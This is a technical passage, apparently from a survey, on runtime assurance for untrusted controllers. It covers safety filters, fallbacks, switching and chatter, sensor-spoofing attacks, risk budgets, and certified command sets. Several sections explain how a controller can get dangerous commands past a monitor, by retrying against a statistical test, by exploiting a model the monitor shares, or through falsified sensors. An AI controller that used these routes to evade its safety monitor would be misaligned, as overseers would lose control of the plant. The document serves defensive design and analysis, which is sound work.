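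All these results come from simulation, and the flight tests assumed ideal conditions. The module predicted the aircraft's movements with the same kind of model that simulated them, with no wind or sensor errors. It also had access to the state of every aircraft and could command all of them at once, which would require fast and reliable communication in real flight. A small measurement error would erase the half-foot margin in the largest test, although a slight breach of the 1,500-foot limit would still be far from a collision.

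Computing time is a further obstacle. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. In the two seconds available, one processor handling fifteen aircraft in turn can simulate only about seven seconds of flight, whereas crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A processor for each aircraft would raise this to 110 seconds, but the baseline controller also needs time to create the plan. The researchers describe their design as turning a difficult proof into a problem of making software run faster, and that problem remained unsolved for large groups of aircraft.

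### What "safe forever" means for different machines

For a car, the obvious way to end a plan is to pull over and stop. Regulations for automated vehicles already require a similar stop, called a minimal risk condition, when the driving system can't cope. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this is only the least risky state available at the time and is not necessarily safe. They list nearly 30 reasons a car might stop and find that the rules contain very little about what should happen next. One international standard requires human involvement before the car can resume its journey, so a car whose plan ends this way has to wait for a person.

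A self-driving car can cause problems by stopping in the wrong place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of one neighbourhood and blocked traffic. In Austin in 2026, a self-driving car reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting until emergency workers moved the car. If the only rule were to avoid collisions, these stops would be safe under the safety theorem. A designer could add a rule against stopping in a traffic lane, but the module would then need plans that reach a better place to stop.

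A car on a motorway may be safer if it keeps moving. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a driving system whose emergency plans can end by switching on a cruise controller proved to keep a safe distance from the car in front. A fixed command could not keep that distance indefinitely, because the right speed depends on the other car. The design therefore relies again on a trusted controller, but only for the simple task of following another vehicle.

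A plan may also stop being safe if the car changes. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines safety over an unlimited future, with separate conditions for situations such as normal driving and a burst tyre. If a tyre could burst while the car follows a stored plan, the module has to verify that the plan works in both situations.

A drone can hover, but only until its battery runs out. Desai and colleagues therefore include the battery charge in the drone's state, and their fallback lands the drone. If b is the current charge, c the most that any commands could use over two checking periods, and L the charge needed to land from the greatest permitted height, the fallback takes over when

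b − c < L.

This is cautious when the drone is flying low, but it avoids recalculating L during the flight. For Black-Box Simplex, it means a drone's plan has to end on the ground, and the drone must have enough charge to get there.

Fixed-wing aircraft have to circle instead of stopping. Every lap of a circle is the same, so if one lap is free of collisions, all the others are too, and checking one lap covers all future time. Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024) use this in *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles*. Their planner only chooses routes that begin and end in collision-free circles, and they demonstrated it on a real aircraft in a steep valley in the Swiss Alps.

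The difficulty is finding room for the circle. The aircraft had to stay between 50 and 120 metres from the ground, and its tightest turn had a radius of about 67 metres. On an even slope at angle α, a level circle of radius R fits between these limits only if

2R sin α < 120 − 50,

which rules out slopes steeper than about 32 degrees. On their maps of real mountains, Lim and colleagues found suitable circles only in the flatter areas. Their model of the aircraft also leaves out wind, which would push it off the circle unless a controller kept correcting its course.

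The F-16 plans end in straight flight, which works only while nothing is ahead. An aircraft flying straight at 807 feet per second and an altitude of 1,000 feet will eventually meet high ground, and the module's rules covered only the flight model's limits and the distance between aircraft. Circling over flat land would avoid this, but only until the fuel ran out. The Stony Brook researchers suggest putting aircraft into circles that do not intersect, to give people time to intervene. For an aircraft in flight, "forever" therefore means until someone can take over or the aircraft can land.

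## What happens to a rejected command

When a decision module rejects a command, the plant still needs a command before the deadline. The module can switch to the baseline controller or a stored plan, as in the designs described so far. It can also replace the rejected command with the nearest safe one, or use a weighted average of the two controllers' commands.

Suppose the car approaching the wall is at x = −2 and v = 1.9, and the advanced controller proposes full throttle, u = 1. Switching applies full braking, u = −1. To find the nearest safe command, the module can work out what h would be after one step of any command u:

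h′ = 0.01 − 0.39u − 0.01u².

This reaches zero at u ≈ 0.026, so the nearest safe command lets the car roll on at almost constant speed. Blending gives

u = (1 − σ) × 1 + σ × (−1) = 1 − 2σ,

where σ is the baseline controller's share. The blended command is safe only if σ is at least about 0.49.

| Response | Command sent | Smoothness | Computation at each step | What has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
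| Switch | −1 | Abrupt | The check alone | The check and the fallback |
| Replace | 0.026 | Gradual if well tuned | The check and an optimisation problem | The constraints, and a fallback for when no solution exists |
| Blend | 1 − 2σ | Gradual | A weighted average | The rule for choosing σ, or a check on the result |

Switching can take very little computing time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a switching module for a wheeled delivery robot. The module looks up safe regions calculated in advance, and each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Adjusting unsafe commands tends to take longer. In the hallway simulation by Kim and colleagues, Backup CBF, which adjusts commands, took about eight times as long per update as model predictive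 shielding, which switches. In their motorway simulation, it took about eleven times as long.

### Finding the nearest safe command

The usual way to find a replacement is a control barrier function filter, which Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering. If the plant is in state z and the advanced controller proposes a, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − a‖² over all permitted commands u,
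subject to Bᵢ(z, u) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Each barrier constraint Bᵢ limits how fast the plant can approach the edge of a safe region. For a barrier certificate h, such as the one for the wall, the constraint is

B(z, u) = (rate of change of h under u) + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. On the edge, it may not fall at all.

For the car, the constraint is −2v(1 + u) + α(h) ≥ 0, which is the same as

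u ≤ α(h)/(2v) − 1.

The filter therefore only has to cap the throttle. If there are several actuators and the command enters the equations of motion linearly, the filter has to solve a quadratic program, a well-understood type of optimisation problem. For other plants the problem can be much harder, and Jäger and colleagues point out that guaranteeing an answer before the deadline is then difficult.

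The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. Hobbs and colleagues simulated the car starting from rest 1.75 metres from the wall, with the untrusted controller proposing full throttle throughout. With α(h) = h, the filter would start to reduce the throttle at 0.66 metres per second, about 1.5 metres from the wall. With α(h) = 10h, it would start at 1.23 metres per second, a metre from the wall. A switching module that checks ten times a second would brake fully at 1.3 metres per second, 90 centimetres from the wall. In their simulations, the filters were likewise slightly more cautious than switching.

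Two conditions together make the filter safe:

1. Any command that satisfies the constraints keeps the plant inside a safe set S.
2. From every state in S, at least one permitted command satisfies all the constraints.

The car meets the second condition because full braking reduces the constraint to α(h) ≥ 0, which is true everywhere in S. When there are several constraints, a single command has to satisfy them all. Hobbs and colleagues' formula for this condition tests each constraint separately, which is not enough if one requires u ≥ 0.5 and another requires u ≤ −0.5, because no command can satisfy both.

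Engineers also need an h whose rate of change depends on the command. The h used here works because it includes the car's speed. The distance to the wall alone would not work, because at any instant it shrinks at the car's current speed, whatever the throttle setting.

The theory assumes that the filter updates the command continuously, but a digital controller holds each command for a whole step. At x = −2 and v = 1.9, the constraint with α(h) = 10h permits u = 0.0263. If the car holds that command for a tenth of a second, h falls slightly below zero, so the car is outside the safe set and will touch the wall. The module therefore has to check the predicted state as well, or add a margin.

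### When no safe replacement exists

The optimisation problem may have no solution if a disturbance pushes the plant out of S, if constraints conflict, or if the actuators are too weak. Suppose a shove leaves the car at x = −1.8 and v = 2, where h = −0.4. With α(h) = h, the filter would need u ≤ −1.1, which the brakes cannot deliver. The car will hit the wall, and the module can at best brake fully to reduce the impact speed to 0.63 metres per second.

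Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter using a region calculated in advance needs no baseline controller in principle, but they recommend having one in case the problem has no solution. The module also needs a command to send if the solver crashes or runs late. A design that replaces commands therefore usually includes everything a switching design needs, plus the filter.

The solver does not have to be trusted. The module can check the solver's answer by substituting it into the constraints, which is a short calculation, and send the fallback command if the answer fails. Sha's sorting example divides the work in the same way. A faulty solver can make the plant perform worse, but it cannot make the plant unsafe as long as the constraints, the check and the fallback are sound.

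*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes predictive safety filters, which look further ahead and take more computation. They search for the command closest to the proposed one that still leaves a complete path to a safe end state. They don't need a large safe region calculated in advance, but they have to solve a planning problem at every step.

### Blending two controllers

Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If an obstacle is straight ahead, steering left and steering right may both avoid it, but their average drives into it. Jäger and colleagues warn that the controllers can cancel each other out in this way, or the plant can settle in a state that neither controller targets.

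Engineers usually make σ depend on the state, so that the baseline controller's share grows as the plant approaches the edge of the safe region. If the advanced controller is a black box, they have to prove that the mixture is safe for every command it might issue. This tends to push σ towards 1 sooner than necessary, which reduces the advanced controller's influence.

The module can avoid that proof by checking the blended command like any other. It raises σ until the result passes, and σ = 1 always passes while the plant is in the safe set, because it gives the baseline controller's command. For the car, this gives the nearest safe command again, 0.026. With several actuators the two methods can differ, since blending can produce only commands on the line between the two controllers' proposals.

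### Mixing plans in a group of robots

Sheikhi and colleagues use "command blending" differently, to mean mixing new and stored plans across a group of robots, without sending any robot an averaged command.

The module can replace only some robots' commands, so the whole group doesn't have to turn back when only two robots are at risk. It starts with the rejected plan and picks one robot, usually one of a pair about to collide. It replaces that robot's commands, for the whole length of the plan, with those from the stored plan, then checks the combination. This check is necessary because robots following different plans can collide even if each plan is safe when the whole group follows it. If the check fails, the module replaces another robot's commands as well and checks again. With n robots, this ends after at most n replacements, because every robot is then following the stored plan, which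 is already known to be safe.

The safety theorem still applies, but the check may have to run many times in one step. If time runs out, the module uses the stored plan for every agent.

The researchers tested this on the task of crossing a circle, with 200 steps per run:

| Robots | Reached target, without blending | Reached target, with blending | Average final distance, without | Average final distance, with |
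|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41.7% | 100% | 19.8 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 8.3% | 99.2% | 22.9 | 0.12 |
| 13 | 0% | 93.9% | 31.8 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 0% | 87.5% | 29.0 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 0% | 80.0% | 25.2 | 4.1 |
| 16 | 0% | 59.1% | 24.3 | 10.0 |

Each robot started 20 units from its target. Without blending, robots in groups of 12 or more ended up farther away on average, because the stored plans drove them outward.

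The paper reports 20 runs for every setting, but the results without blending do not fit that number. For 11 robots, the average of 41.67% and standard deviation of 51.49 are exactly what 12 runs would produce if all the robots arrived in five runs and none arrived in the other seven. The gap between the two methods is too large for this discrepancy to change the conclusion. The figures also suggest that without blending the whole group tended to succeed or fail together, as one would expect when a single risky pair can turn every robot back.

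Sheikhi and colleagues add that mixing plans is unsuitable when either all the agents or none of them should complete a task.

### Giving control back

After an override, the module has to decide when the advanced controller may command the plant again. In an unlatched design, such as Black-Box Simplex, control returns as soon as the advanced controller's command passes the check.

A latched design keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues give three kinds of condition: a fixed time, a particular plant state, or a human operator's decision. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground. Some industrial robots stop when a person enters the work area and can resume automatically under defined conditions.

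*Dwell time* is the standard way to set a fixed period. Switching too often between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, so the fallback must run at least until the plant has had time to settle. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* also describes average dwell time, which allows an occasional quicker switch as long as switches are far enough apart on average.

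Jäger and colleagues replaced the fixed period with a test of the state. Their module returns control to the unverified controller once the robot is well inside an ellipsoid around its intended path, which saves time when recovery is quick. They argue from switched-systems theory that no waiting period is needed there. That theory requires every controller to bring the plant closer to its target, and an unverified controller may not. After the handover, safety therefore depends on the module checking each command.

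Returning control to a human, or waiting for one, takes longer. Gao and colleagues note that if the handover may take longer than the remaining safety margin allows, the robot needs a safe way to wait. They also distinguish a robot that has reached a safe state from one that can continue its task. An arm that has put down a mug in an emergency is safe, but it can't continue a plan that depends on still holding the mug. The advanced controller has to start from fresh observations, and the module should discard any commands computed before the override.

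### Rapid switching back and forth

An unlatched module can switch between controllers many times a second, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the car starts from x = −2 and v = 1.9, the advanced controller proposes full throttle at every step, and the module switches to full braking whenever it rejects a command. The car brakes for a second, accelerates for a single step, then brakes again until it stops half a centimetre from the wall and begins to back away. From then on, the module alternates forever between two steps of full throttle and two of full braking. The car rocks back and forth over one centimetre, with the command reversing five times a second.

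The car never breaks the rule, but chatter would cause problems in a real car. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators, interrupted equipment and uncomfortable passengers among them.

A common remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. The Sant'Anna pendulum monitor did this with its two thresholds. For the car, the module might return control only once the car is half a metre from the wall. This makes the switching less frequent but does not end it, because a controller that always commands full throttle will keep driving the car back to the wall.

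Another remedy is a minimum time between switches. The fallback can safely be made to keep control for a minimum time, but if the same rule applied to the advanced controller, the module would have to execute commands it had rejected. Jäger and colleagues also had to prevent chatter between fallbacks, since their module can choose from several. During a recovery, it switches only to a fallback with a shorter worst-case recovery time than the current one. The switching must end because the number of fallbacks is finite.

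Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters to cure chatter, whereas Jäger and colleagues cite chatter as a reason to avoid filters. Both can be right, depending on how the engineer chooses α. The cap on the car's throttle is α(h)/(2v) − 1, so an error in h changes the cap more when α is steep and the car is slow. Suppose the measured position jumps by a centimetre while the car is moving at 0.1 metres per second. With α(h) = h, the cap moves by 0.1. With α(h) = 10h, it moves by 1, which is half the range from full braking to full throttle.

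The one-step rule that gave 0.026 is also abrupt. It uses up all the car's margin in one step, so the nearest safe command on the next step is full braking. With α(h) = h, the filter would instead brake at about nine-tenths of full strength from the start and ease off as the car neared a stop.

### Why the fallback needs a deadline

A fallback can keep a plant safe indefinitely without returning it to a state where the advanced controller can work, so one override could end the mission. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, argue that a fallback for Simplex therefore has to recover the plant within a set time as well as keep it safe.

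A slow recovery also requires longer rollouts, and any assumption about the surroundings must hold for longer. Jäger and colleagues' module, for example, needs the path's curvature for the longest time the recovery could take.

Adhikary and Dey turn the deadline into a requirement on a Lyapunov function V. Let R be the greatest distance from the target to the edge of the safe operating region, r the shortest distance from the target to the edge of the region where the advanced controller normally works, and N the number of steps before the deadline. They require V to shrink at each step by at least the fraction

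1 − (r/R)^(2/N).

If r is half of R and the fallback has 20 steps, V has to fall by at least 6.7% per step. At that rate, V falls to a quarter of its starting value over the 20 steps, which would halve the distance because V grows with the square of the distance.

That last inference holds only if V weights all directions equally. If its level sets are ellipsoids twice as long as they are wide, V can fall to a quarter of its value while the distance to the target stays the same. The proof leaves out the constant that accounts for this. Including it would raise the requirement in this example to 12.9% per step.

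The researchers then search for a control law that meets the required rate and has the largest safe region. They tried this on linearised models of an aircraft's pitch and an inverted pendulum, with controllers that update every 20 to 300 milliseconds. For the aircraft, they found usable fallbacks at five update periods with a one-second deadline and at nine with a 2.5-second deadline. For the pendulum, they found them at three update periods with a two-second deadline and at eight with a 2.5-second deadline. With a one-second deadline, the pendulum's safe regions were too small to be useful.

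With a tighter deadline, the fallback returns control sooner but can guarantee recovery from fewer states, so the module has to intervene earlier. In simulation, every trajectory the researchers plotted recovered in time. Their method also makes each fallback run for at least two steps before another change, to prevent rapid switching. It applies only to linearised models, and they have not tested it on a physical machine yet.

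### Measuring interference

Suppose a run lasts K steps, and at step k the advanced controller proposes aₖ and the plant executes uₖ. Engineers can measure how much the module interferes in three ways:

- The number of overrides is the number of steps at which uₖ differs from aₖ.
- Their total size is the sum of ‖uₖ − aₖ‖ over all the steps.
- The distance from danger is the value of h at each override, or the time left before a recovery would come too late.

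Hobbs and colleagues add the size of the safe set, because a larger set gives the advanced controller more room to operate. The developers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system did not count a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

A filter, which sends the nearest command that passes the one-step test, minimizes interference only at each step taken alone. Over the car's first two seconds, the filter overrides all 20 commands, with a total change of 39, while switching overrides 19, with a total change of 38. On the first step, the filter changed the command by about one unit less than switching did, but this left no margin, so the car had to brake fully on every step that followed. Switching preserved enough margin for one step of throttle later on.

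A low number of overrides could mean that the advanced controller is good or that the module is missing dangerous commands. Hobbs and colleagues therefore suggest comparing modules on the same, possibly faulty, controller.

### When two safety limits conflict

An aircraft may have one module whose fallback is to pull up to avoid hitting the ground and another whose fallback is to turn away from a no-fly zone. Each fallback may be sound, but if the aircraft is heading towards a hillside with the zone just beyond it, both modules may try to take control at once.

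Hobbs and colleagues describe the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, which handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. If an aircraft is heading toward both a hill and a no-fly zone, it pulls up to clear the hill and may enter the zone before the module that avoids such zones can turn it. Whether this is acceptable depends on the zone. Keeping the modules separate makes each easier to verify and replace, but it makes the component that chooses between them harder to verify.

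The underlying problem is that the intersection of two safe sets may not itself be a safe set. A state can be in both sets even though each fallback would take the plant out of the other set. Suppose a truck is following the car, and a second module forbids braking at more than half strength so that the truck does not hit the car. The state x = −2, v = 1.9 is in the wall module's safe set, because full braking would stop the car in time. It is also in the truck module's safe set, because the car can brake gently. But no command sequence satisfies both rules, since at half strength the car can stop within two metres only from 1.41 metres per second or less.

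Connecting the modules in series does not help. If the first changes the command to −1 and the second changes it to −0.5, the car hits the wall, because the module closest to the actuator sets the final command. Combining both rules in a single optimisation problem at least reveals the conflict, since the problem has no solution, but by then it is too late to avoid breaking one of the rules.

The modules have to account for each other before the plant reaches such a state. An integrated design can search for a manoeuvre that satisfies every rule. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, which combines protection against the ground and other aircraft, discards any manoeuvre that would avoid another aircraft but hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this integration adds a lot of cost and development time.

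*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) keeps components separate by giving each one a contract that lists what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. The contracts are needed because the components affect one another, which rules out giving each one an independent Simplex system. Engineers derive each component's switching rule from its own contract, so they do not have to analyse every combination of states in the whole system.

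The aircraft's ground module might guarantee that a recovery takes at most five seconds. At 200 metres per second, the aircraft covers a kilometre in that time, so the no-fly module would have to turn the aircraft away at least a kilometre earlier than it would on its own.

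## Wrong models, poor sensors and repeated proposals

A decision module that receives every command and has a sound fallback can still approve a dangerous command. It predicts each command's effect from a model of the plant and a measurement of the plant's state, and either can be wrong. If the check is a statistical test, the controller can also get a bad command approved by proposing many.

### When the plant no longer matches its model

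The car is two metres from the wall, moving at 1.9 metres per second. The module calculates that full braking would stop it with about 20 centimetres to spare. If the road slopes down towards the wall, which the model leaves out, and the slope adds 0.2 metres per second squared, full braking slows the car at only 0.8 metres per second squared. The car then needs 2.26 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.64 metres per second. The safety proof is still valid, but it applies only to a car on level ground.

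Physical damage can have the same effect. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor that compares the plant's measured motion with what the model predicts. On the slope, the difference is 0.2 whatever command the car is executing, so the monitor works even while a faulty controller is driving. A filter smooths rapid fluctuations in this difference. RSimplex hands control to the baseline controller if the smoothed difference exceeds what ordinary modelling error could produce, or if the plant reaches the edge of its safe region.

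The baseline controller must also handle the changed plant. It estimates the disturbance and subtracts it from its own command, so on the slope it would brake slightly harder than usual. The researchers prove that the plant stays within a fixed distance of the path an undisturbed plant would follow, and they shrink the safe region by that distance. But their proof puts no limit on the size of the command. A car that is already braking fully cannot brake harder, so it would need a larger margin.

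In simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, the researchers tripled the strength of the disturbances at a random moment and made them fluctuate faster. Over 5,000 runs, the monitor detected 99.9% of these failures within 0.2 seconds. It missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second because the filter smoothed it away. In that case, the plant drifts to the edge of the safe region, and the second rule triggers the switch. The second rule also has to catch a controller that sends random commands, which the monitor cannot detect because the plant still responds to the commands as the model predicts.

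Wang and colleagues assume that the sensors and actuators work and that engineers know in advance how far damage could change the plant's behaviour. If a car's brakes were worn, for example, its measured and predicted motion would differ only during braking, so a controller that never braked would keep the fault hidden until the module needed the brakes. Damage can also change what is safe, since a cracked wing may not withstand speeds that were safe before, but RSimplex keeps its safety limits fixed.

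### When the controller and the module share a bad sensor

The advanced controller and the decision module usually read the same sensors, so one bad reading can cause errors in both. If a range sensor reports that the wall is ten metres away when it is two, the controller may propose full throttle and the module will approve it.

An attacker can exploit this. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) simulates an attack that shifts the estimated state towards the middle of the safe set. The safety filter therefore does not intervene while the real plant moves into danger. The plant stayed safe when the filter allowed for the largest estimation error the attack could cause.

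Extra sensors help only if there are enough of them. Suppose one range sensor reports two metres to the wall and another reports one. If either could be faulty, no calculation can show which is right. A third sensor can, provided that at most one of the three is faulty. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear plants with noise-free measurements. Suppose an attacker controls q sensor channels. The module can both guarantee safety and avoid interrupting a plant that is well within its limits only if the state can still be worked out after removing any 2q channels. The number is 2q because the attacker can falsify q channels so that q correct ones look like the false ones.

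When the sensor readings are consistent with several states, a module can still be safe if it switches to the fallback whenever any of those states is dangerous. Al-Eryani compared several monitors on a simulated mobile network, where a learned controller balances the load between cells and relies partly on measurements from users' phones. One monitor acted on a single consistent state, which the attacker could choose. It never switched to the fallback, and the load deviation reached 53 times the safety limit. The monitor that considered every consistent state switched at step 13, and the deviation peaked at 58% of the limit. The attacker can still trigger the fallback at will by pushing the plant towards the limit, which reduces performance but doesn't compromise safety.

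The module needs only enough of the state to tell whether a safety rule is at risk, which may be less than the full state. In Al-Eryani's network, using only the necessary part raised the number of corrupted channels the system could tolerate from one to two when the rule concerned a single cell, and to three when it concerned the total load. Trusted sensors helped more. Three counters inside the base stations, which the attacker could not influence, raised the number from two to six because they alone were enough to determine the state.

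Cameras are harder to protect, because a neural network usually has to turn the image into an estimate of the state. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) assume that an attacker can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. At every step, a neural network verification tool bounds the state estimates the network could give for any image within that range. The filter widens these bounds to allow for the network's ordinary error and accepts a command only if it is safe from every state within them.

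In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second, an attack on the camera images steered the unprotected aircraft off it. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and each check took about 0.03 seconds of a 0.1-second step. In a second simulation, which used distances to four landmarks, a standard safety filter that relied on the estimated state failed, while GUARDIAN kept every run safe.

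When no command is safe from every possible state, GUARDIAN sends the one with the best worst case. Its proof assumes that steering in one direction helps in all the states that matter. That assumption is reasonable near the edge of a runway, but not for an obstacle that could be slightly to the left or right. The verification tool also becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, likewise work out all the plausible states, and tested their filter on real drones under sensor attacks. Tests with accurate sensors reveal little about how a filter will behave with bad ones. In preliminary simulations of a humanoid robot, *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) found that one filter, PFM, caused far more collisions when its distance readings were noisy. The same filter had the fewest collisions when the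 readings were only delayed.

### A budget for the probability of danger

The safe sets and reachable sets described so far require disturbances to stay within known limits. Engineers often model noise with a bell curve, which allows disturbances of any size, so there is always some chance that the plant ends up in danger, whatever the module does. Under such a model, the module can only guarantee an upper bound on the probability of danger over a stated period.

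Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed a module of this kind and called the architecture Safe-visor. Its baseline controller, the Safety Advisor, always chooses the command that minimises the probability of danger. Its decision module, the Supervisor, lets the advanced controller take additional risks up to a budget ρ for the whole run. At step k, it accepts a command if

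(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ) × (1 − d) ≥ 1 − ρ.

Here sᵢ is the probability that the plant would get through the i-th step so far without reaching danger, given the command it executed. In the last factor, d is the probability that the plant reaches danger before the end of the run if it executes the proposed command and the baseline controller then takes over.

Suppose the budget is 1% and two earlier commands each carried a 0.1% risk, so the product of the past terms is 0.998. A command with d = 0.7% passes because 0.998 × 0.993 is about 0.991. A command with d = 0.9% fails because 0.998 × 0.991 is about 0.989. The module has to keep track of past risks because small risks add up. If it allowed a 1% risk at each of 40 steps, the total risk would be 33%.

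The researchers calculate d quickly by dividing the safe states into a fine grid and working backwards from the end of the run. They store the lowest achievable probability of danger for each grid cell and each number of remaining steps. They tested the method with a deliberately bad controller in two simulations, with a million runs each.

| | Room heating | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | Stay between 19 and 21 °C for 6 hours | Keep traffic density below 20 for 13.6 hours |
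| Advanced controller | Never turns the heater on | Changes the traffic light at every step |
| Risk budget | 1% | 0.05% |
| Safe runs, advanced controller alone | 0% | 0% |
| Safe runs, baseline controller alone | 99.18% | 99.989% |
| Safe runs with Safe-visor | 99.02% | 99.958% |
| Advanced controller's commands accepted | 19.12% | 8.51% |
| Average time per check | 33 µs | 32 µs |

Both systems stayed within budget. In the heating task, the baseline controller alone failed in 0.82% of runs, so most of the 1% budget covered risk that no controller could avoid.

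The proof that the rule always respects the budget has a gap. Suppose the budget is 1%, the run has two steps, and the baseline controller would face no risk if it ran from the start. The advanced controller's first command has a 0.5% chance of immediate danger. Otherwise it leads with equal probability to a good state, where the baseline controller faces no further risk, or to a poor one, where it faces a 1% risk. The total risk is just under 1%, so the module accepts the command. If the plant reaches the good state, the module can accept a second command with a 0.5% risk, because 0.995 × 0.995 is just above 0.99. But the plant still faces a 1% risk if it reaches the poor state, so the overall probability of danger is about 1.25%.

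The rule lets the controller take more risk in runs that have been lucky so far, without accounting for the runs that were unlucky. A safer method is to start with the baseline controller's risk for the whole run, add the extra risk of each accepted command, and refuse any command that would take the total above ρ. In the example, the first command brings the total close to ρ, so the module would refuse the second.

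The method also assumes that the module knows the plant's exact state and the distribution of the noise. The original guarantee applies to the grid, which only approximates the plant. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) accounts for the difference between the grid and the plant, and handles more complicated rules, such as rules about the order of events. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extends the design to plants that an opponent also tries to influence, and tests it on a quadrotor following a ground vehicle.

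### Why repeated proposals can defeat a test

Safe-visor calculates the risk of a command from a known state. Other modules estimate it, for example by simulating a random sample of disturbances or asking a learned model to score the command. Such a test sometimes approves a dangerous command by chance. Suppose it does so for 5% of the dangerous commands it checks, and the advanced controller may propose another command after each refusal. If every proposal is dangerous and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through in k tries is

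1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. Wan and colleagues point out that the controller does not have to be hostile for this to happen. Many planners generate a batch of candidates and use one that passes, or try again after a refusal.

The risk from repeated proposals depends on how the test's errors are related. If the test makes the same error on every dangerous proposal, retrying leaves the risk at 5%. In the worst case, the test never errs on more than one of the proposals, and the risk after k tries is k × 5%, which reaches 100% after 20 tries. A 5% error rate for single proposals is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a controller that can make unlimited proposals.

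A planner can have a similar effect without receiving a refusal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a learned model predicts too optimistically. A planner that compares a thousand commands and proposes the best-scoring one may therefore propose the one its model overrates most. If the decision module uses the same model, it will make the same mistake. The survey adds that evaluating a controller with such a model is worth little unless the model is sufficiently independent of the controller.

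Limiting the number of commands the controller can propose would help, but the limit has to apply to the whole run, because a controller refused at one step can try again at the next. Wan and colleagues instead change what the module certifies.

### Certifying a whole set of commands

In their design, the module calculates a set of commands that it classifies as safe before it checks any proposals. It then accepts a proposal only if it belongs to the set. If there is a 1% probability that the set contains even one unsafe command, the controller has at most a 1% chance of getting an unsafe command accepted at that step, however many it proposes.

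To construct the set, the module first calculates a range of states that very probably includes the true one, then keeps only the commands that are safe from every state in the range. Suppose the car is exactly two metres from the wall, and the module is 99% confident that its speed is between 1.8 and 1.9 metres per second. At 1.8, one more step of full throttle would be safe. At 1.9, the highest safe command is 0.026, as calculated earlier. The certified set therefore contains every command up to 0.026.

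The controller can now propose a thousand commands, and the module will compare each with the same limit. If the true speed is in the range, none of the accepted commands is dangerous. If it is outside the range, some may be. The chance that it is outside is 1% however many commands the controller proposes, because they all depend on this one possible error instead of each having its own.

Wan and colleagues' first theorem has two parts. The first shows that, in a single step, the highest probability with which any controller can get an unsafe command accepted equals the probability that the set contains one. No controller can exceed this probability, because only commands in the set are accepted. A controller can reach it if it knows the true state and picks an unsafe command whenever the set has one.

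The second part covers a run of T steps:

probability of breaking a rule ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.

- Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the module's calculated range during the run.
- εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the module certifies a command that is not safe from every state in the range.
- η is the probability that the safety argument made at design time fails, for example because the fallback does not work as intended.

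None of these terms depends on the controller, so the limit is the same for every controller. A bad controller still lowers performance, because the module refuses more of its commands.

If the module works out the set with a fixed, provably correct calculation, every εₜ is zero and the limit is Γ + η. Wan and colleagues recommend this, so that estimating the state is the only statistical part of the module. The original Simplex design is a special case in which the module also knows the state exactly, so Γ is zero too.

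The theorem has several conditions besides the rule that no command bypasses the module:

- The design-time argument must hold for every controller, with a failure probability of at most η. It has to show that certified commands and the fallback together keep the plant within the rules.
- Nothing the controller reports may make the certified set less reliable.
- The controller's random choices must be independent of the module's.
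- The range of states must be reliable whichever commands the controller chooses.
- There is only one module, not several that each guard different actuators.

The fourth condition and the statistics behind Γ are easy to get wrong. If a state has 13 variables and the module calculates a separate 95% range for each, the chance that all 13 ranges are right is only 51% when the errors are independent. The ranges must also hold for the whole run. At 100 steps a second, a 0.1% chance of error at each step adds up to 100% in ten seconds, so the sum no longer gives a useful upper limit on the chance of an error during the run. Engineers need a method whose stated confidence applies to all steps of the run together.

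The limit is only as reliable as the plant model. If damage changes how the plant responds, the certified set may contain dangerous commands even when the state estimate is correct, and the controller can find them by trying enough proposals.

### When two states look the same

A certified set can be safe but too small to be useful. Wan and colleagues' second theorem shows that sometimes no module can avoid this.

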